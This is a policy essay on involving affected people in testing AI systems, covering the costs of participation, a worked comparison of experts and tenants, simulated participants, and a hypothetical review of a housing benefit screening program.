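People sometimes stop a system without any formal power to do so. In 2019 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn planned to replace tenants' keys with facial recognition. According to Gilman's *Democratizing AI*, the tenants worried that the technology was less accurate for women and people of color and that the landlord might use the data to evict them. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. This worked, but it required tenants to know about the plan in advance and be able to get legal help. Few benefits applicants would know which program was going to score them.

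Environmental law offers a more orderly model. A 1969 US law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and take public comments before approving them. Gilman, a law professor, reports that agencies have abandoned some projects that the public was likely to oppose. She also cites a National Academies review that found participation is associated with better decisions on average. But well-run agencies may be better at both consulting people and making decisions, so participation may not be the cause.

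### What participation costs

Few projects publish a full account of what they spent. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 participatory AI projects recruited people and found that many details were missing from the published papers. For their own study, they contacted ten AI researchers they already knew of and paid the five they interviewed $50 each for an hour.

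Paying participants is often a small part of the cost. Twenty residents who tested a system for three hours each at that rate would cost $3,000, much less than the salary of a staff member who spent three months finding and supporting them. Gilman lists transport, food, childcare, interpreters and technical advisers among the things organisers may have to provide, and recommends that every project's budget have a separate line for participation. A New York University team is working on a crisis reporting system in Malawi. *To be truly participative* reports that travel, translation and pay for community meetings there came to more than typical AI development budgets, but gives no amounts.

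Organisers can save money by recruiting whoever is easiest to reach, but the saving is not worthwhile if the people they miss would have found something new. Most of the projects that Kim and colleagues examined recruited a system's users or the people who labelled its data. One project on a tool for healthcare workers left out patients, partly because they were hard to involve. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 70% of AI practitioners said their samples were not inclusive enough.

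Calendar time is better documented than cost. Samiksha's pilot took about three months, the Pickering group needed about a year and less than £110,000, and the Swedish farmers met for more than two years. Much of this time went into building models or writing questions, so testing a finished system should be quicker. Finding people and earning their trust may still take longer than the testing.

Payment can also make testers less independent. To reduce this risk, the developer could pay a legal advice charity or an ombudsman to choose and pay the testers, under a contract that lets the testers publish their findings. For testers who receive benefits, payment might count as income and reduce those benefits. The organisers would need to settle this before anyone signed up.

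### The price of one more confirmed failure

A developer can compare affected people with experts by dividing the cost of adding each group by the number of confirmed failures that only that group found. The cost should include pay, recruitment, support and checking false alarms.

In the earlier example, the chatbot for tenants has 80 general failures and 20 that depend on a tenant's circumstances. Ten experts have found about 75 of the 100, and the developer has £15,000 left. It could hire six more experts at £2,500 each, including the time spent checking their reports. Or it could spend £9,000 on recruitment, a coordinator and an independent adviser, and £1,200 on each of five tenants: £600 in pay for 30 hours, £200 for travel and childcare, and £400 for checking reports. These prices are invented.

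| How the developer spends £15,000 | New failures found | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Six more experts | 8.2 | £1,830 |
| Five tenants, each with a 20% chance of finding a context-dependent failure | 12.9 | £1,160 |
| Five tenants, each with a 5% chance | 5.6 | £2,660 |

The tenants are good value only if they are better at finding failures that depend on their circumstances. A developer could check this with a small trial before paying for a large one.

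A simple count also treats all failures as equally important. In the second row, about 11 of the 13 failures the tenants found are context-dependent, compared with about two of the eight the extra experts found. If the developer most wants to prevent context-dependent failures, the relevant cost is about £8,000 for each one the experts found and about £1,400 for each one the tenants found.

The first test is the most expensive because it includes the cost of setting up the group. If the developer kept the coordinator's contacts and avoided that £9,000 next time, a test with five tenants would cost £6,000. At the same success rate on a new set of failures, each failure found would cost about £460. The actual saving would be smaller, since people move away and somebody has to stay in touch with the rest.

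### Can AI make participation cheaper?

Participatory modelling is slow partly because somebody has to turn what people say into equations. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) propose giving this job to a language model. Researchers describe the problem in writing, and the language model picks out the parts of a mathematical model, suggests other points of view, combines them and writes a program. People check and correct the result at each step.

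The researchers tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems: how much pollution a town should release into a lake, and how a wind-power company should bid in an electricity market. They got acceptable programs after a few corrections. The lake problem is a standard example with published code, which ChatGPT may have seen in training. They chose the electricity problem partly because earlier studies had programmed it in different ways. Neither test used a description from a real farmer or resident, who might leave out something that seemed too obvious. The suggested points of view could also steer a meeting, as the snakebite example did in India.

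Other researchers want to simulate the participants too. A system called Panelyze uses the chatbot Claude to play patients from groups that health research often leaves out. The simulated patients discuss a project in a debate led by another simulated character, and they help produce material such as plain-English summaries. Its creators present Panelyze as a first pass before researchers consult real people.

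Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, argue that using chatbots to imitate patients could push real patients out. A chatbot produces text from patterns in its training data, which may misrepresent those patients or include little about them. Its answers may also be skewed towards what researchers want to hear. Even if the simulation were accurate, researchers would lose what they learn by working with patients, and patients would gain no influence. Three of the four authors work in patient involvement, so they have a professional interest in the question, and their paper makes an argument without reporting an experiment. They do support some uses of AI, such as making involvement more accessible.

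Their objection is strongest when an organisation uses simulated patients as evidence of consent or consultation, and weaker when it uses them to find faults. If a simulated tenant notices that some advice would get hostel residents evicted, the organisation has still found a real fault. How useful this is depends on how often it happens. A chatbot that gives bad advice about hostels may also miss the problem when it plays a hostel resident, and running a hundred copies would not help if they all missed it.

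Researchers could test this by giving a real panel and a simulated one the same system and comparing the confirmed problems each finds. Until then, developers could run simulated tenants first, because they cost very little, and count the problems they find as part of the expert testing. Money for real tenants should then go towards finding problems the simulated ones missed. The real tenants should not see the simulated panel's list until they have made their own.

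### A benefits-screening program under review

Suppose a city wants a program to choose which housing benefit applications its staff should investigate. The city first asks recipients whether the program should be built and sends their answer to the elected councillors. If the councillors approve the project, the city, the experts and the recipients agree in writing on what will count as a failure, how they will rank failures and what will stop the launch. They do this before testing because it is easy to relax a standard after seeing the results.

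The city's ombudsman then recruits eight experts and eight recipients and pays both groups. Each person has 30 hours over two weeks. Everyone gets a plain explanation of the program, its list of risk factors and 200 past applications with the names removed. They can change an application and see how the score changes. The city keeps the exact threshold secret so that nobody can use the test to learn how to avoid an investigation. The recipients also have their own statistician, who can ask for comparisons between groups but sees only totals.

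The groups work separately. A clerk rewrites their reports in the same style and removes signs of who wrote them, because the panel might otherwise trust the experts more. The panel has a welfare lawyer, a caseworker from another city and a recipient who did not take part in the testing. The panel checks each report against the benefit rules and, where possible, reruns the program. It also checks a random sample of applications that nobody reported, to estimate what both groups missed.

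Five of the reports might look like this:

| Report | Found by | Panel's verdict | Severity | City's written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each move between hostels raises the risk score | Recipients | Confirmed | Critical | Removed this factor |
| The program reads a blank savings box as zero | Experts | Confirmed | Serious | Corrected the form and the program |
| Pay that varies from week to week looks like hidden income | Both | Confirmed | Serious | Now uses a three-month average |
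| Foreign names raise the score | Recipients | False alarm | None | Published a test with the names changed |
| Old debts should not count against anyone | Recipients | A question of fairness, not fact | None | Referred to councillors |

The experts could easily miss the first problem. If 2% of applicants live in hostels, only about four of the 200 applications would come from hostel residents. The fourth report is wrong about names, but the statistician should still compare nationalities, because another factor could have the same effect.

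The panel can rate severity using three measures from HUDERIA: how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The hostel problem is critical because someone could lose their bed if a payment is delayed, even though it affects few applicants. The city must answer every confirmed report within two weeks. The official who signs for the remaining risk also signs the answers, and the ombudsman publishes them along with the false alarms.

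The stopping rule has to cover both launch and testing. In this example, the city cannot launch while any critical failure remains. After corrections, both groups test again, and testing ends after a round with no new critical failures and no more than two serious ones. If the program has not passed after three rounds, the project goes back to the councillors, who can cancel it. This limit prevents the recipients from blocking the program indefinitely and the city from testing until everyone is too tired to object.

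A round that turns up no problems is weak evidence about a small group, so the city should also test that group directly. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of hostel residents' applications, a random sample of 300 of them would contain no wrong flags only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Finding none would be good evidence that the rate was below 1%. The city might need several years of records to find 300 such applications, and would need a separate sample for each group it was worried about.

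The first round could take about three months, with six weeks for recruitment and briefing, two weeks each for testing, confirming reports and making corrections, and one week for retesting. Although that is a long delay for a company, it is short compared with the ten years a city may use the program.

If the city buys the program, the seller may refuse to hand over its code. The two US memos suggest that an agency could then either submit test cases to the program and study its answers, or give the cases to the seller and ask for the results. The second option is riskier because the seller could train the program on those cases. The recipients could hold back half of their test cases for the final round.

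### When almost anyone could be affected

The city knows whom to invite because it knows who applies for housing benefit, but nobody has a list of the people a general-purpose chatbot will affect. They include its users, but also a tenant whose landlord uses it to write an eviction letter and a patient whose doctor asks it about a drug. Because the chatbot has no single purpose, testers cannot agree in advance on everything that would count as a failure. No elected council can decide for all these people whether the chatbot should exist.

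A random sample of the public is a fair way to hear common opinions, but it can miss small groups. If a group makes up 0.5% of the population, a sample of 200 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members.

Recruiting from particular communities means that someone has to choose which ones to include, and the people left out will not be there to object. At £15,000 each, tests with 50 communities would cost £750,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. But people belong to more than one community, and a Deaf asylum seeker may have problems that neither Deaf citizens nor hearing asylum seekers would notice. Fifty communities make 1,225 possible pairs, and testing with every pair would cost more than £18 million.

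Starting from uses instead of communities would be more practical. The developer could pick uses where a mistake does serious and lasting harm, such as advice on medicines, benefits or eviction, and recruit people who depend on that advice. It could run the full review for each use and hold back only those that fail. For example, a chatbot might launch without offering advice on eviction if the developer can block such questions reliably. If it can't, the developer would have to delay the whole release over a critical failure in one use.

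Organisations that build the chatbot into their own services can do the rest. A housing charity, for example, knows its tenants and what it wants the chatbot to do for them, so it can run much the same review as the city. But it cannot retrain the underlying model, so its tenants' findings can prevent the same failure elsewhere only if the developer accepts reports from the charity, answers them and adds the failed questions to its tests for the next version.
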